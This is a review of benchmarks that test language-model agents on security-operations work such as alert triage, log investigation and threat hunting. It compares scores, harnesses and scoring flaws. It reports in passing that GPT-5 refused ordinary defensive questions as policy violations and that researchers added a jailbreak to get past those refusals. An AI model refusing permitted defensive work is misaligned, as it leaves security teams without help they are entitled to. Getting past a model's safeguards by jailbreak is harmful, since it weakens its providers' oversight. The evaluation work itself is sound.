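Scores also depend a good deal on the set-up around the model. With at most 15 turns, GPT-4o scored 0.26 with the basic prompt and 0.354 when the prompt included three worked examples. It scored 0.390 with ExpeL, in which the agent first draws up rules from practice questions and then looks up similar cases as it works. That is slightly more than o4-mini scored with the basic prompt and more turns. With up to three attempts per question, GPT-4o reached 0.563, but only because the harness decided when to retry by checking the answer key, which a SOC doesn't have for a live incident.

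Another experiment with GPT-4o shows how much the benchmark depends on the alerts. Wu and colleagues changed which logs the agent could search:

| Logs available | Only the period of the attack | All 44 days |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts and raw logs | 0.260 | 0.248 |
| Raw logs only | 0.213 | 0.184 |
| Alerts only | 0.459 | 0.382 |

GPT-4o did best when it had no raw logs. The questions come from the alert tables, so the answers are there too, and the other tables mostly hindered it. A good score is therefore evidence that a model can connect alerts that other software has already raised. It is weaker evidence that the model can investigate attacks that evade detection, where an analyst has only the raw logs. Adding data from the rest of the 44 days made little difference, partly because the questions tend to mention when the events happened.

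### Reading audit logs without searching

Unlike ExCyTIn-Bench, AuditBench uses raw records of what programs did on Linux and Windows computers, and the harness gives the model the whole log in pieces, so the model doesn't have to search. Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues at the University of Chicago, the University of California, Berkeley, and Google introduced it in *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026).

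The benchmark has 51 scenarios. The team produced 25 of them by carrying out attacks or ordinary work on virtual machines. The other 26 come from OpTC, a large public collection of logs from DARPA, the US military's research agency. Most of the OpTC scenarios cover only 20 seconds, with the attack in the middle, so the search is already narrowed to around the time of the attack before the model starts.

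Each model does four kinds of task. One is alert triage. In the other three, the model has to find particular kinds of attacker activity and say when they happened:

- **Persistence:** changes that let the attacker keep access to the computer.
- **Lateral movement:** connections through which the attacker could control another computer.
- **Exfiltration:** copying sensitive files to an outside machine.

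Raw Windows logs are too long for a model to read in practice. The log of one five-minute scenario has 1.2 million lines. Anand and colleagues therefore used a tool that reduces a log to a list of subjects, actions and objects, such as a program writing to a file. This cut the five-minute log to 5,198 lines. The harness passes the shortened logs to the model 400 lines at a time.

The results below are for the compact logs, with the two sources of scenarios added together. In each cell, the first number is how many attacks the model found and the second is how many false alarms it raised:

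| Model | Triage (10 attacks) | Persistence (9) | Lateral movement (24) | Exfiltration (7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 10 / 15 | 5 / 3 | 2 / 3 | 7 / 3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 7 / 12 | 7 / 8 | 5 / 12 | 5 / 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 / 134 | 8 / 42 | 11 / 45 | 7 / 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 / 133 | 7 / 25 | 12 / 41 | 7 / 18 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10 / 24 | 4 / 18 | 5 / 19 | 3 / 5 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro found all ten attacks in the triage task, but it also flagged 134 of the 166 harmless pieces of log. A model gets credit for an attack if it flags any piece of that scenario, so a model that flags nearly everything will rarely miss an attack. GPT-5 did much better, finding all ten attacks with 15 false alarms.

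For the other three tasks, Anand and colleagues divide the false alarms by the number of log lines, which makes the rates look tiny. Gemini 2.5 Pro's false-positive rate for persistence is about 0.06%, but 42 of its 50 reports of persistence were wrong.

Lateral movement was the hardest task. GPT-5 flagged few connections and found only two of the 24 malicious ones, while Gemini 2.5 Flash found half of them but also flagged 41 harmless ones. The smaller models often did as well as the larger ones. However, each task had so few attacks that finding one or two more is weak evidence that a model is better.

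Changing the log format or the prompt could affect results as much as changing the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro found four of five persistence attacks in the team's own compact logs and raised eight false alarms. With raw logs of the same scenarios, it found all five and raised no false alarms. Llama 4 Maverick, however, did better with the compact logs on every task. A more detailed prompt raised GPT-5 mini's F1 for persistence from 0.12 to 0.58, mainly by reducing false alarms. The team had refined that prompt by studying false alarms in some of the benchmark's own scenarios, so part of the gain may not carry over to other logs. Anand and colleagues warn against using their benchmark to rank models without trying different set-ups for each.

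### Suspicious names and convincing explanations

The models usually made different mistakes. On the compact logs, 350 distinct false alarms came from only one or two of the five models, and 19 came from four or five. Anand and colleagues suggest combining several models to reduce false alarms. Acting only on alarms raised by most of the models would remove many false ones, but it could also discard real attacks that only one model detected. That would be a serious loss for lateral movement, where three of the five models found no more than five of the 24 connections.

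The researchers read the models' reasoning for the 19 shared false alarms. In 18 cases, several models relied heavily on the names of files, programs or scheduled tasks. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro cited a task named "clear_logs" as the most damning evidence of an attack, and GPT-5 flagged the same task because it ran a file called DeleteArchiveSecurity.bat. DARPA's labels mark the scenario as harmless, and administrators do delete old logs. An analyst inside the organisation could look up the task or ask whoever created it.

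Models also treated the order of events as suspicious in 17 of the 19 cases, for instance when one system program started another that then ran a script. Four of the 19 may not be clear mistakes, because they involve actions, such as turning off system integrity checks, that some security teams would want to investigate.

When a model did find an attack, its explanation was usually accurate. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared each explanation with a description of the real attack and rated it from 1 to 5. The average ratings were 3.8 for triage, 4.6 for lateral movement, 4.4 for persistence and 4.2 for exfiltration. Two of the researchers also rated 30 explanations. They agreed with each other only moderately, and Gemini's ratings were within one point of their consensus 93% of the time.

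These ratings leave out the explanations for false alarms, which matter just as much to an analyst deciding whether to believe the model. The reasoning about "clear_logs" cites real log lines and sounds confident, so a well-argued explanation is little help in telling a real attack from a false alarm.

### Fixed budgets on Splunk's competition data

Splunk, which sells a widely used SIEM, runs a competition for defenders called Boss of the SOC (BOTS). The first edition's data have been public since 2017 and cover two attacks on a fictional company, Wayne Enterprises: a website defacement by a group called Po1s0n1vy and an infection with Cerber ransomware. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) uses these data to study how much investigation a model can do for a given amount of money.

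The agents answered 31 questions worth 10,300 points. They could search the logs in Splunk as often as they liked and make a few outside lookups per question, such as checking who had owned a website address. A wrong answer revealed a hint, which reduced the points for a later right one. For 23 of the questions, the agents also received the questions and answers from earlier in the investigation. This follows the order of the competition, but it makes the test easier than reconstructing an attack from scratch.

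Each model attempted every question three times and could spend up to $2.10 per attempt. Kassianik and colleagues also ran most of the leading models without any tools, to see how many answers they already knew or could guess:

| Model | Points with tools (%) | No tools, earlier answers given (%) | No tools, question only (%) | Tool calls per attempt | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
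| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.9 | 74.8 | 50.0 | 6 | $0.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 92.1 | 39.3 | 18.4 | 17 | $0.36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4 | 77.2 | 50.5 | 15 | $0.48 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4 | 19.9 | 14.6 | 3 | $0.34 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 83.7 | 18.9 | 13.1 | 20 | $0.32 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0 | 62.1 | 54.9 | 16 | $0.61 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 73.0 | – | – | 48 | $0.47 |

(The paper gives a cost of $2.98 per 1,000 points for Opus 4.8. That seems to divide the cost of all three runs by the points from one, so a single run would cost about a third as much.)

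Opus 4.8 has the highest score, but it got half the points when given only the questions, without the logs. Splunk's data and answers have been online for years, so the model has probably seen some of them in training. Fable 5's results are more persuasive evidence that a model can investigate. It got 20% of the points without tools and 88% with them, using about three tool calls per attempt. Kassianik and colleagues conclude that anyone using public data of this kind should also test the model without tools before treating its scores as a measure of skill.

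Scores can also change between runs of a model with the same name. The researchers ran the three GPT-5.6 models again after OpenAI had verified their account for security work. Sol's score on attack tasks rose from 9% to 87%, because it had refused almost all of them in the first run. On the BOTS questions, all three models' scores fell by between 12 and 14 points. Kassianik and colleagues don't attribute this drop to the verification, since OpenAI may have changed other things between the runs. The drop is larger than the gap between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Luna in the table.

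### Why extra spending helped attackers more

For comparison, Kassianik and colleagues used Cybench, a set of 39 capture-the-flag tasks. They took the completed runs and worked out what each model would have scored if every attempt had stopped at $0.80:

| Model | Attack tasks: $0.80 → full budget (%) | Investigation: $0.80 → full budget (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6 → 74.4 | 91.3 → 93.9 |
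| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1 → 86.3 | 73.0 → 73.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5 → 94.0 | 74.1 → 81.0 |

They explain the difference by noting that spending more on an attack task gives the agent a longer run, with more chances to try commands and recover from false starts. In an investigation, an agent that has overlooked the important field in the logs often makes many more queries that don't help. DeepSeek v4 Flash made about seven times as many tool calls per attempt as Opus 4.8 and scored 21 points lower.

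This is a plausible account of DeepSeek v4 Flash, but the figures are only weak evidence for a general rule. Opus 4.8 already had 91% of the investigation points at $0.80, so it had little left to gain. GPT-5.5 showed the opposite pattern, gaining more on investigation than on attack. A fourth model, DeepSeek v4 Pro, gained four points on investigation and none on attack, but its limit for the attack tasks was $0.75, so the comparison could not have shown a gain.

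The researchers also doubled DeepSeek v4 Flash's spending limit on the BOTS questions to $4.20, and its score rose by less than a point. This barely tested the effect of more spending, because the model spent an average of $0.47 per attempt under the lower limit and $0.42 under the higher one. In 14 of its 93 attempts under the higher limit, it reached a separate cap of 250 messages.

The best investigations were also cheap, which is the more useful finding for a SOC. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 needed few queries and cost about a third of a dollar per question, excluding the Splunk servers and analysts' time checking the answers.

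### Sec-ACE and the rankings for attack and defence

Cisco released a broader open benchmark, Sec-ACE, on 2 December 2026. Its 1,294 challenges cover capture-the-flag contests, attacks on live systems, defence, and repairing software flaws (Yang and Karbasi, 2026). Agents do the defensive tasks with a command line and file tools, and the harness marks their answers against a key.

The defensive part has 37 scenarios with 325 questions. *GPT-6 пошла в атаку, Claude заняла оборону* (Antipov, 2026), a report for the Russian site SecurityLab, describes tasks that involve searching telemetry from Windows and Active Directory (Microsoft's system for managing accounts on a network), reconstructing what attackers did, and analysing phishing campaigns. Questions about the same scenario share logs, so the 325 questions provide less independent evidence than 325 questions with separate logs would.

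Cisco has published results for 28 models, as of 10 November according to 商傳媒's *資安代理人防禦成效難量化 開源基準Sec-ACE測評出爐* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. A different model leads in defence than in attack:

| Part of Sec-ACE | Leading model | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Capture the flag (850 tasks) | GPT-6 Cyber | 78.9 |
| Attacks on live systems (229) | GPT-6 Cyber | 86.9 |
| Defence (325 questions) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 76.6 |
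| Repairing flaws (178) | Claude Fable 5.1 | 74.7 |

The Sec-ACE results don't show that models good at attack are poor at defence. Ten of the 28 models have no attack results, and those ten hold seven of the eight best defence scores, so readers can't tell from Sec-ACE how well most of the best defenders would have done at attack. According to Yang and Karbasi, eight of the ten lack attack results because their providers refused the attack tasks or don't offer them.

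Kassianik and colleagues' results suggest that skill at attack tasks and skill at investigation are somewhat correlated. Fable 5 refused all 117 of its attack attempts, so its attack score of zero reflects its restrictions. Among models that attempted both kinds of task, Kimi K3 scored 86% on attack and 87% on investigation, while GLM 4.7 Flash scored 26% and 38%. GPT-5.4 Mini is an exception: it scored 29% on attack and 75% on investigation, although it had a lower spending limit for the attack tasks. Defensive scores are still the better guide for a security team choosing a model to investigate incidents, because a provider's rules can change an attack score from almost nothing to nearly 90%.

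Some defensive tasks were much harder for models than the overall score suggests. Antipov reports a best result of 64.3% on questions about hunting for threats in Windows telemetry. Those questions specify what the agent should find, but in *Cyber Defense Benchmark*, Chona, Kozlov and Kumar (2026) gave agents raw Windows logs without such questions, and no model passed.

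## Tests of alert triage and of hunting without a given question

In ExCyTIn-Bench, Wu and colleagues ask the agent a prepared question about an attack that is known to have happened. An analyst usually starts with less, such as an alert that is probably harmless or telemetry in which nobody has noticed anything yet. Several benchmarks from 2026 test models under conditions closer to the analyst's.

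### SIABench's incidents and alerts

*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* introduces SIABench, a benchmark from researchers at Concordia University and Canada's defence research agency. The benchmark has 25 incidents to investigate and 135 alerts to triage.

The incidents are free exercises from three websites that train junior analysts, and together they contain 229 questions. Each exercise includes evidence such as a recording of network traffic, a copy of a computer's memory or a suspicious document. The agent works on a Linux machine with security tools, where it can run commands and install anything else it needs. It receives one question at a time. A separate call to the same model condenses long outputs before the agent reads them.

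The agent still gets questions, but the researchers rewrote them to contain fewer hints. One exercise asked which address had run a port scan, a probe for open services on a computer. The new version asks whether there is any evidence of a port scan and, if so, which address ran it. GPT-4o mini had answered the original question with the target's address, because it looked only at the volume of traffic. With the new wording, it compared connections to individual ports and got the answer right. Rewriting can also make a task harder. When the researchers removed the word "PHP" from a question about a web address, Claude 3.5 Sonnet searched for other kinds of file and missed the address.

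The table shows the average percentage of questions that seven of the 11 models answered correctly in each scenario:

| Model | Memory (7 scenarios) | Malware (6) | Network traffic (8) | Emails, logs and phishing kits (4) | All 25 | Scenarios fully solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78.6 | 74.4 | 88.5 | 84.5 | 81.7 | 8 |
| GPT-5 | 76.3 | 75.7 | 88.4 | 80.5 | 80.7 | 5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.0 | 68.9 | 68.6 | 80.7 | 71.0 | 4 |
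| GPT-4o | 57.0 | 58.9 | 50.6 | 72.6 | 57.9 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 43.8 | 53.2 | 48.2 | 55.3 | 49.3 | 1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 24.2 | 36.5 | 26.7 | 52.8 | 32.5 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.3 | 8.3 | 3.1 | 22.9 | 7.0 | 0 |

Even the best model fully solved only eight incidents. A scenario has about nine questions, so a model that gets four in five right will usually miss at least one. One error can also cause others, because an agent that can't extract a malicious PDF from the network traffic can't answer the later questions about it. The two leading models recognised nearly all the signs of reconnaissance, such as port scans, but only about three-quarters of the signs that an attacker was trying to avoid detection.

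The researchers obtained GPT-5's score only by adding a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past refusals, because the model treated the defensive questions as violations of its usage policy. A security team using GPT-5 without the jailbreak might have got fewer answers.

Solutions to these exercises are online, so the researchers renamed the files, reworded the scenarios and ran some newer exercises to check for contamination. On seven network exercises released after both models' training cutoffs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 60% of the questions and GPT-4o 37%, compared with averages of 69% and 51% on SIABench's own network scenarios. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* concludes from the unchanged ranking that contamination probably had little influence, but the lower scores suggest it may have had some. GPT-5 answered 17 of 20 questions correctly on exercises newer than its own cutoff, close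 to its SIABench average.

For the triage tasks, the researchers ran two intrusion-detection programs on recorded network traffic. They gave the model each alert with a piece of the recording and asked whether the alert was a true or a false positive. They tested only four models on these tasks:

| Model | Attack alerts recognised (of 55) | Harmless alerts recognised (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52 | 80 |
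| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 54 | 73 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 51 | 68 |
| GPT-4o mini | 47 | 46 |

The task is easier than triage in a real SOC, where the same figures would make GPT-5 an excellent analyst. The model never has to work out where to look. The researchers also separated harmless traffic from attack traffic before they generated the alerts, so the recording that comes with a harmless alert shouldn't contain an attack that could confuse the model.

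### ALERT-BENCH's searchable SIEM

ALERT-BENCH gives the agent a single alert and a working SIEM, which it must search for any other information. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, by a team from Virginia Tech, Google and North Carolina State University, presents the benchmark. The researchers replayed four days of recorded activity from a public dataset through Wazuh, an open-source SIEM, which raised alerts as the records arrived. Their sample has 1,247 alerts, of which 225 are related to an attack.

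The agent can look up related alerts, search for a user or an internet address, count events and look for unusual patterns. It then closes the alert or passes it on to an analyst. The researchers ran OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on every alert with five common ways of organising a model's reasoning, and then with AIDA, a design of their own. Some of the counts below follow from the rates and F1 scores in the paper:

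| Method | How it works | Attack alerts missed (of 225) | Miss rate (%) | Harmless alerts passed on (of 1,022) | All alerts passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Up to three searches, then a verdict | 91 | 40.4 | 1 | 135 |
| ReAct | Up to five searches, each chosen after reading the last result | 116 | 51.6 | 15 | 124 |
| Self-Consistency | Three ReAct investigations and a majority vote | 122 | 54.2 | 3 | 106 |
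| Self-Refine | An investigation, then a review of its own verdict | 115 | 51.1 | 65 | 175 |
| Chain-of-Verification | An investigation, then checking questions that it writes and answers itself | 158 | 70.2 | 69 | 136 |
| AIDA | Separate agents investigate, challenge and judge | 7 | 3.1 | 12 | 230 |

Direct-Prompt, the simplest of the five existing methods, did best. Chain-of-Verification processed more than six times as much text per alert as Direct-Prompt and missed 67 more attack alerts.

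Many of the missed attacks followed searches that found nothing. ReAct closed 98.6% of the attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, and 30.3% when at least one did. The agents tended to treat an empty result as evidence that the alert was harmless, though it may mean only that the agent chose the wrong time window or search term. Most alerts are harmless, so this habit usually leads to the right verdict. Across the five methods, investigations that found no records ended in 937 correct closures and 211 missed attack alerts. The empty searches may not have caused all of these misses, since some alerts may leave little evidence to find.

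Longer investigations made this worse. Direct-Prompt and ReAct made similar decisions on the 120 attack alerts for which both found records, escalating 85 and 79 respectively. But ReAct ended up with no records much more often. The agents also didn't search harder before closing an alert than before escalating it, although a wrong closure may be final.

Asking the model to check its own verdicts introduced more mistakes than it corrected. Self-Refine changed 95 verdicts, correcting 16 mistakes and introducing 79. Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 and introduced 132. In most of Self-Refine's changes, the model found no new evidence and only reinterpreted what it already had.

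### How AIDA cut the misses

AIDA divides the work among four components. The Strategist decides what to search for and proposes a verdict. The Executor, a program with no language model, runs the searches and records whether each one succeeded, failed or found nothing. The Adversary sees the proposed verdict and the evidence, but not the Strategist's reasoning, and points out contradictions or gaps. The Judge then decides, or asks for another round of searching, up to three. The Judge can close an alert only if there is evidence of a harmless explanation or the investigation was thorough enough to justify closing it.

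In one case the alert was for a successful login to an email account. The Strategist found seven such logins from one address in three minutes and concluded, with 95% confidence, that they came from an attacker's script. The Adversary objected that the address was internal, that no login had failed, and that email programs often reconnect like this. The Judge correctly closed the alert as harmless.

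AIDA missed seven attack alerts, compared with 91 for Direct-Prompt. It sent analysts 95 more alerts than Direct-Prompt did, of which 84 were related to the attack and 11 were harmless. AIDA cost about 11 cents per alert and Direct-Prompt about 1.6 cents, so a SOC with 10,000 alerts a day would pay roughly $1,100 a day instead of $160.

The debate between agents explains less of this improvement than one would expect from the design. In the main test, the Judge overturned the Strategist 31 times, each time correctly stopping a harmless alert that the Strategist would have passed on. It never restored an attack alert that the Strategist had dismissed. In a further test on 300 of the alerts, the Strategist alone caught 50 of the 54 attack-related alerts, as many as the full system, while processing less than a fifth as much text. Adding the Adversary and the Judge only reduced the number of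 harmless alerts passed on from five to one.

The Strategist's instructions probably account for much of the gain. In them, the researchers warn that a missed attack is worse than an unnecessary investigation, that a search that finds nothing doesn't show an alert to be harmless, and that the alert's text may be the only evidence of scanning activity. This advice is sensible, but it fits the test unusually well, because nearly all the attack alerts came from scanning and the researchers had refined the instructions on 170 other alerts from the same four days.

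The attack alerts are also repetitive. Of the 225, 126 came from the attacker guessing the names of hidden folders on a website and 94 from probing a WordPress site for flaws. Two detection rules for web-server errors produced 220 of the attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A program that escalated every alert from those two rules and closed the rest would have missed five attack alerts and raised no false alarms, beating AIDA on both counts. Nobody would know in advance to write that program, and ordinary visitors to a busy website also cause such errors. But a test like this rarely requires a model to distinguish an attack from harmless activity that triggers the same rule.

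Missing an alert also doesn't always mean missing the attack. A SOC that receives 134 alerts about one scan, as it would with Direct-Prompt, will probably notice the scan. But missing one of the two alerts about an attacker gaining administrator rights, as AIDA did, could matter far more than missing dozens of alerts about folder names.

The researchers compared the methods on only this scenario, which they chose because it had the fewest alerts. They ran only AIDA on a second scenario from the same collection, which had 337 alerts and a more varied attack that included password cracking and data theft. AIDA missed one of the 20 attack alerts and passed two harmless ones on. That is encouraging for AIDA, but there is no Direct-Prompt result to compare it with.

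### Simbian's hunt through raw logs

In threat hunting, the agent gets a store of telemetry and has to find which records belong to an attack, without even an alert to start from. Simbian, a company that sells AI tools for security operations, built its Cyber Defense Benchmark around this task in April 2026.

Chona and colleagues started with public recordings of 106 attack procedures on Windows computers. A simulator combines these into longer campaigns, shifts the times and changes the names, so that a model can't rely on having seen the originals. Each campaign becomes a database of 75,000 to 135,000 log records. The agent searches it with SQL and must submit the exact timestamp of every malicious event. According to Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn’t ready to replace cybersecurity jobs*, the agent also gets a short threat briefing and may make up to 50 queries.

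To pass, a model must find at least half of the malicious activity under every ATT&CK tactic, which Chona and colleagues consider the minimum for working unsupervised. None of the five models they tested passed. Claude Opus 4.6 met the threshold on five of 13 tactics, while GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and Gemini 3 Flash didn't meet it on any. On average, Opus 4.6 correctly flagged only 3.8% of the malicious events.

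The company's publicity uses a much higher figure. Security Today (2026) reported that Opus 4.6 detected an average of 46% of the attack evidence per tactic, with 63% on its best tactic and 25% on Collection, the gathering of data to steal. Black Hat MEA gives both kinds of score for a larger run with 11 models:

| Model | Coverage score (0 to 1) | Malicious events flagged (%) | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
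| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.46 | 4.49 | $17.98 |
| GPT-5 | 0.17 | 2.24 | $1.07 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | – | 1.44 | $0.19 |

The 46% coverage score therefore comes from a different way of scoring the same kind of hunt, not from a tenfold improvement in the model. The lower figure is the share of individual malicious events found. The coverage score is an average over tactics, and it probably gives credit for catching any part of an attack procedure. If a campaign's ten procedures produce 1,000 malicious events, an agent that flags 40 of those events, spread over five procedures, has found 4% of the events but half of the procedures.

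The event count makes the result look worse than it is for a SOC, because an analyst who has one solid clue from each stage of an attack can find many of the related records from there. The 46% can make the result look too good when it is compared with the 50% pass mark, as in MSSP Alert's *New Simbian benchmark shows cyber defense limits of AI models*. The comparison suggests that Opus 4.6 fell just short, but the pass mark applies to each tactic separately, and in the paper the model failed on eight of the 13 tactics.

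According to Black Hat MEA, some models also treated the task as finished and stopped before using all their queries. A hunter doesn't know how many malicious events there are and has to decide when to stop looking.

Chona and colleagues derived the answer key from Sigma rules, so a SIEM running the same rules should flag the same events without a language model. The benchmark is a useful test of whether a model can rediscover what known rules would catch, but it can't show whether the model would find an attack that those rules miss.

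The larger run included Claude Opus 4.7, but there seem to be no published results for any later model, including Claude Opus 4.8 and the GPT-5.6 models that did well on Splunk's competition questions. Simbian offers the full benchmark and records of the hunts on request, so an outside team could test the newer models if the company agreed.

### Two smaller tests

LimaCharlie, which sells a security operations platform, released an open benchmark called ASW-Bench in March 2026. *What Frontier Models Can Actually Do in a SOC* (Ballmer, 2026) describes its single attack scenario, in which a detection fires and the model must investigate with the platform's command-line tools, determine how far the attack has spread and write a report. The models ran in their makers' own coding tools, with no extra instructions or training for the task.

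Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet, Gemini and OpenAI's Codex all found the malicious program and its connection to the attacker. Only the two Claude models found the stolen credentials. They also noticed that someone had erased event logs, which Codex missed. None of the four found the data the attacker had collected and sent out through DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses. Ballmer acknowledges that the test environment may have made this impossible to detect. One scenario is not enough to rank the models, but LimaCharlie published the raw outputs, so readers can check what each model did.

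When a model misses the theft of data, its report can look ordinary and may give the reader no warning that the investigation is incomplete. Single-alert tests, by contrast, give the model almost nothing to investigate. In *Possibilities and limitations of using large language models (LLMs) for alert classification*, Rieger, Shah and colleagues (2026), most of them at the University of Gloucestershire, gave eight models 178 alerts from a laboratory network. The models had no tools and no information about surrounding events. Of the alerts, 104 came from staged attacks and 74 from harmless activity, such as an administrator mistyping a password three times.

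GPT-4o flagged 98 of the 104 attack alerts but also flagged 52 of the 74 harmless ones. GPT-4.1 raised only 22 false alarms but missed 31 attack alerts. The best F1 came from a linear support vector machine, a much older and cheaper classifier that relies on telling words and fields in the alert. It had the advantage of training on other alerts from the same laboratory, while the language models received no examples. Still, a SOC with a few hundred labelled alerts of its own could try such a classifier before paying for a language model.

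The models scored badly at assigning priorities, partly because of the answer key. Rieger and colleagues used the severity that the detection software had given each alert as the correct answer. The software rated 136 of the 178 alerts "low", so at least 62 of the 104 attack alerts must carry that label. A model that recognised one of those attacks and marked it urgent lost points.

### Harness or model?

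In ALERT-BENCH, the researchers varied the harness and the model separately. With GPT-4.1 throughout, F1 ranged from 0.371 with Chain-of-Verification to 0.958 with AIDA. They then kept AIDA and changed the model, using the smaller set of 300 alerts:

| Model in AIDA | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.980 | 0.926 | 0.952 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.980 | 0.926 | 0.952 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.635 | 1.000 | 0.777 |
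| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.868 | 0.611 | 0.717 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.578 | 0.759 | 0.656 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.104 | 0.093 | 0.098 |

A poor choice of either can ruin the result. Size does not predict which model will work, since Qwen3.5 9B matched GPT-4.1 and beat open models many times larger. This helps a SOC that wants to keep its telemetry on its own machines, but the result is based on only 54 attack alerts, nearly all of them about scanning.

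SIABench's experiments suggest that newer models need less help. When the researchers gave the agent all the questions about an incident at once, GPT-4o's score on network traffic fell from 51% to 30%, and GPT-5's fell from 88% to 75%, still well above GPT-4o's higher score. Telling Claude 3.5 Sonnet to reason before each command raised its malware score from 35% to 69%, but *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* reports no significant difference for GPT-5, which reasons without being told to.

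Nobody seems to have checked whether this also holds for triage. The main ALERT-BENCH comparison used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. A current model might not treat a search with no results as a sign that nothing is wrong, even in a simple harness. Until someone tests this, the miss rates of 40% to 70% are best read as a warning about GPT-4.1 in those five set-ups.

Simbian places more emphasis on the harness. The company says that models need a "sophisticated harness" for defensive work and that it has reached 95% accuracy in customers' systems with some of these techniques, according to SecurityBrief. Simbian sells such a harness, and its benchmark doesn't measure how much a better one helps, because every model ran in the same simple ReAct loop, according to the company's announcement on Business Wire. In Simbian's 2025 leaderboard, models running inside the company's own agent completed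 between 61% and 67% of the tasks, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Simbian launches new security benchmark with AI SOC LLM Leaderboard*, but those tasks involved investigating alerts, which is easier than hunting through raw logs without an alert.

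## Company tests on data that outsiders cannot see

Simbian's figure of 95% accuracy comes from its customers' systems, so nobody outside the company can check it. Security companies hold material that most open benchmarks lack, including records of real incidents and the verdicts of the analysts who handled them. Some have tested language models on this material, or in private laboratories, and published the scores without the data. Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, has a similar index that is partly open and tests work on software flaws rather than SOC work.

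### Turning questions into database queries

Sophos' *Benchmarking the Security Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2024) covers 14 models from the 2023 generation, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and three sizes each of Meta's Llama 2 and Code Llama. Far better models have replaced all of them, so the scores are out of date. The design is still worth knowing because later benchmarks set similar tasks and had similar scoring problems.

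In the first task, the model turned an analyst's plain-language request into SQL. One request was for any Ubuntu processes that the user "admin" had run from the computer "db-server". The prompt described every table and gave three sample requests with their correct queries. This is much easier than ExCyTIn-Bench, where the agent has to discover what the tables contain and decide what to look up.

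Sophos tested each model on 100 queries. It first checked whether the model's query matched the expected one exactly. If not, it ran both on a test database and compared the results. Finally, it used GPT-4 to judge whether the two queries were equivalent.

Neither of the last two checks is fully reliable. If every process on "db-server" is an Ubuntu process, a query that forgets to filter for Ubuntu would return the right rows there but the wrong ones on another network. GPT-4 also judged its own queries as well as the others, and it may have been more lenient with SQL similar to its own.

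GPT-4 got 88% right. Code Llama 34B and two Claude models, Claude 2 and Claude Instant, each got 85%. Sophos calls GPT-4 the top performer, but a lead of three queries in 100 is too small to support that. The usual 95% margin of error for a percentage is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the share of right answers and n is the number of queries.

| | Score | Margin of error | Likely range |
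|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88% | ± 6.4 points | 82% to 94% |
| Each of the three models behind it | 85% | ± 7.0 points | 78% to 92% |
| GPT-4's lead | 3 points | ± 9.5 points | 6 points behind to 12 points ahead |

The last row combines the two margins: 1.96 × √(0.88 × 0.12 ÷ 100 + 0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 100) = 0.095. Sophos would have needed about 1,000 queries per model to tell an 88% model from an 85% one by this method.

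The calculation treats the models' answers as separate samples. If every model translated the same 100 requests, as seems likely, it is fairer to compare two models only on the requests that one got right and the other got wrong. At best for GPT-4, there were just three of these and it got all three right. But if the two models were equally good, each would have an even chance of being the one that got such a request right, and one model or the other would get all three right one time in four. Even this result would therefore be weak evidence that GPT-4 was better.

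The scores do support Sophos's other conclusion, that the task was easy for several models. An analyst would still have had to check the queries, since even GPT-4 got about one in eight wrong. A wrong query may run without an error and return nothing, and in ALERT-BENCH an empty result often led GPT-4.1 to close an alert about a real attack.

### Summaries marked against GPT-4's drafts

For its second task, Sophos used 310 incidents from the SOC that runs its managed detection and response service, in which Sophos analysts monitor customers' systems. Each incident was a series of events whose format depended on the sensor that recorded them. The model had to fill in a template with a short summary, the ATT&CK techniques, the affected computers, the active users, and the files and commands involved.

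Sophos compared the results with "gold standard" summaries in five ways. It checked whether the model had extracted all the relevant details and, where a detail didn't match exactly, measured how much the two pieces of text differed. It also used three standard measures of similarity between whole texts: BERTScore, METEOR, and a comparison using OpenAI's ADA2 model, which represents each text as a list of numbers.

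GPT-4 did best on every measure, but it had also written the first drafts of the gold standard, which Sophos's analysts then corrected. Sophos acknowledges that this gave GPT-4 an unfair advantage, especially on measures that represent texts as numbers.

A simplified example shows how the advantage arises. Suppose the gold standard contains the sentence "The admin account was locked after repeated failed logins", which GPT-4 drafted and an analyst left alone because it was true. Two models then summarise the same incident, and the score is the share of the reference's nine words that each repeats in the same order:

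| Summary | Words in common | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The admin account was locked following repeated failed logins | 8 | 89% |
| Repeated failed logins locked out admin | 3 | 33% |

Both sentences are correct and equally useful to an analyst, but the first scores higher because its wording is closer to the reference. METEOR and the other measures penalise synonyms and changes in word order less, though they still score a summary higher for resembling the reference.

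The drafts also influenced which facts the reference contained. A reviewer is more likely to correct a false statement in a draft than to notice that something is missing. If GPT-4 left out a suspicious file and the analyst didn't add it, another model would get no credit for reporting it.

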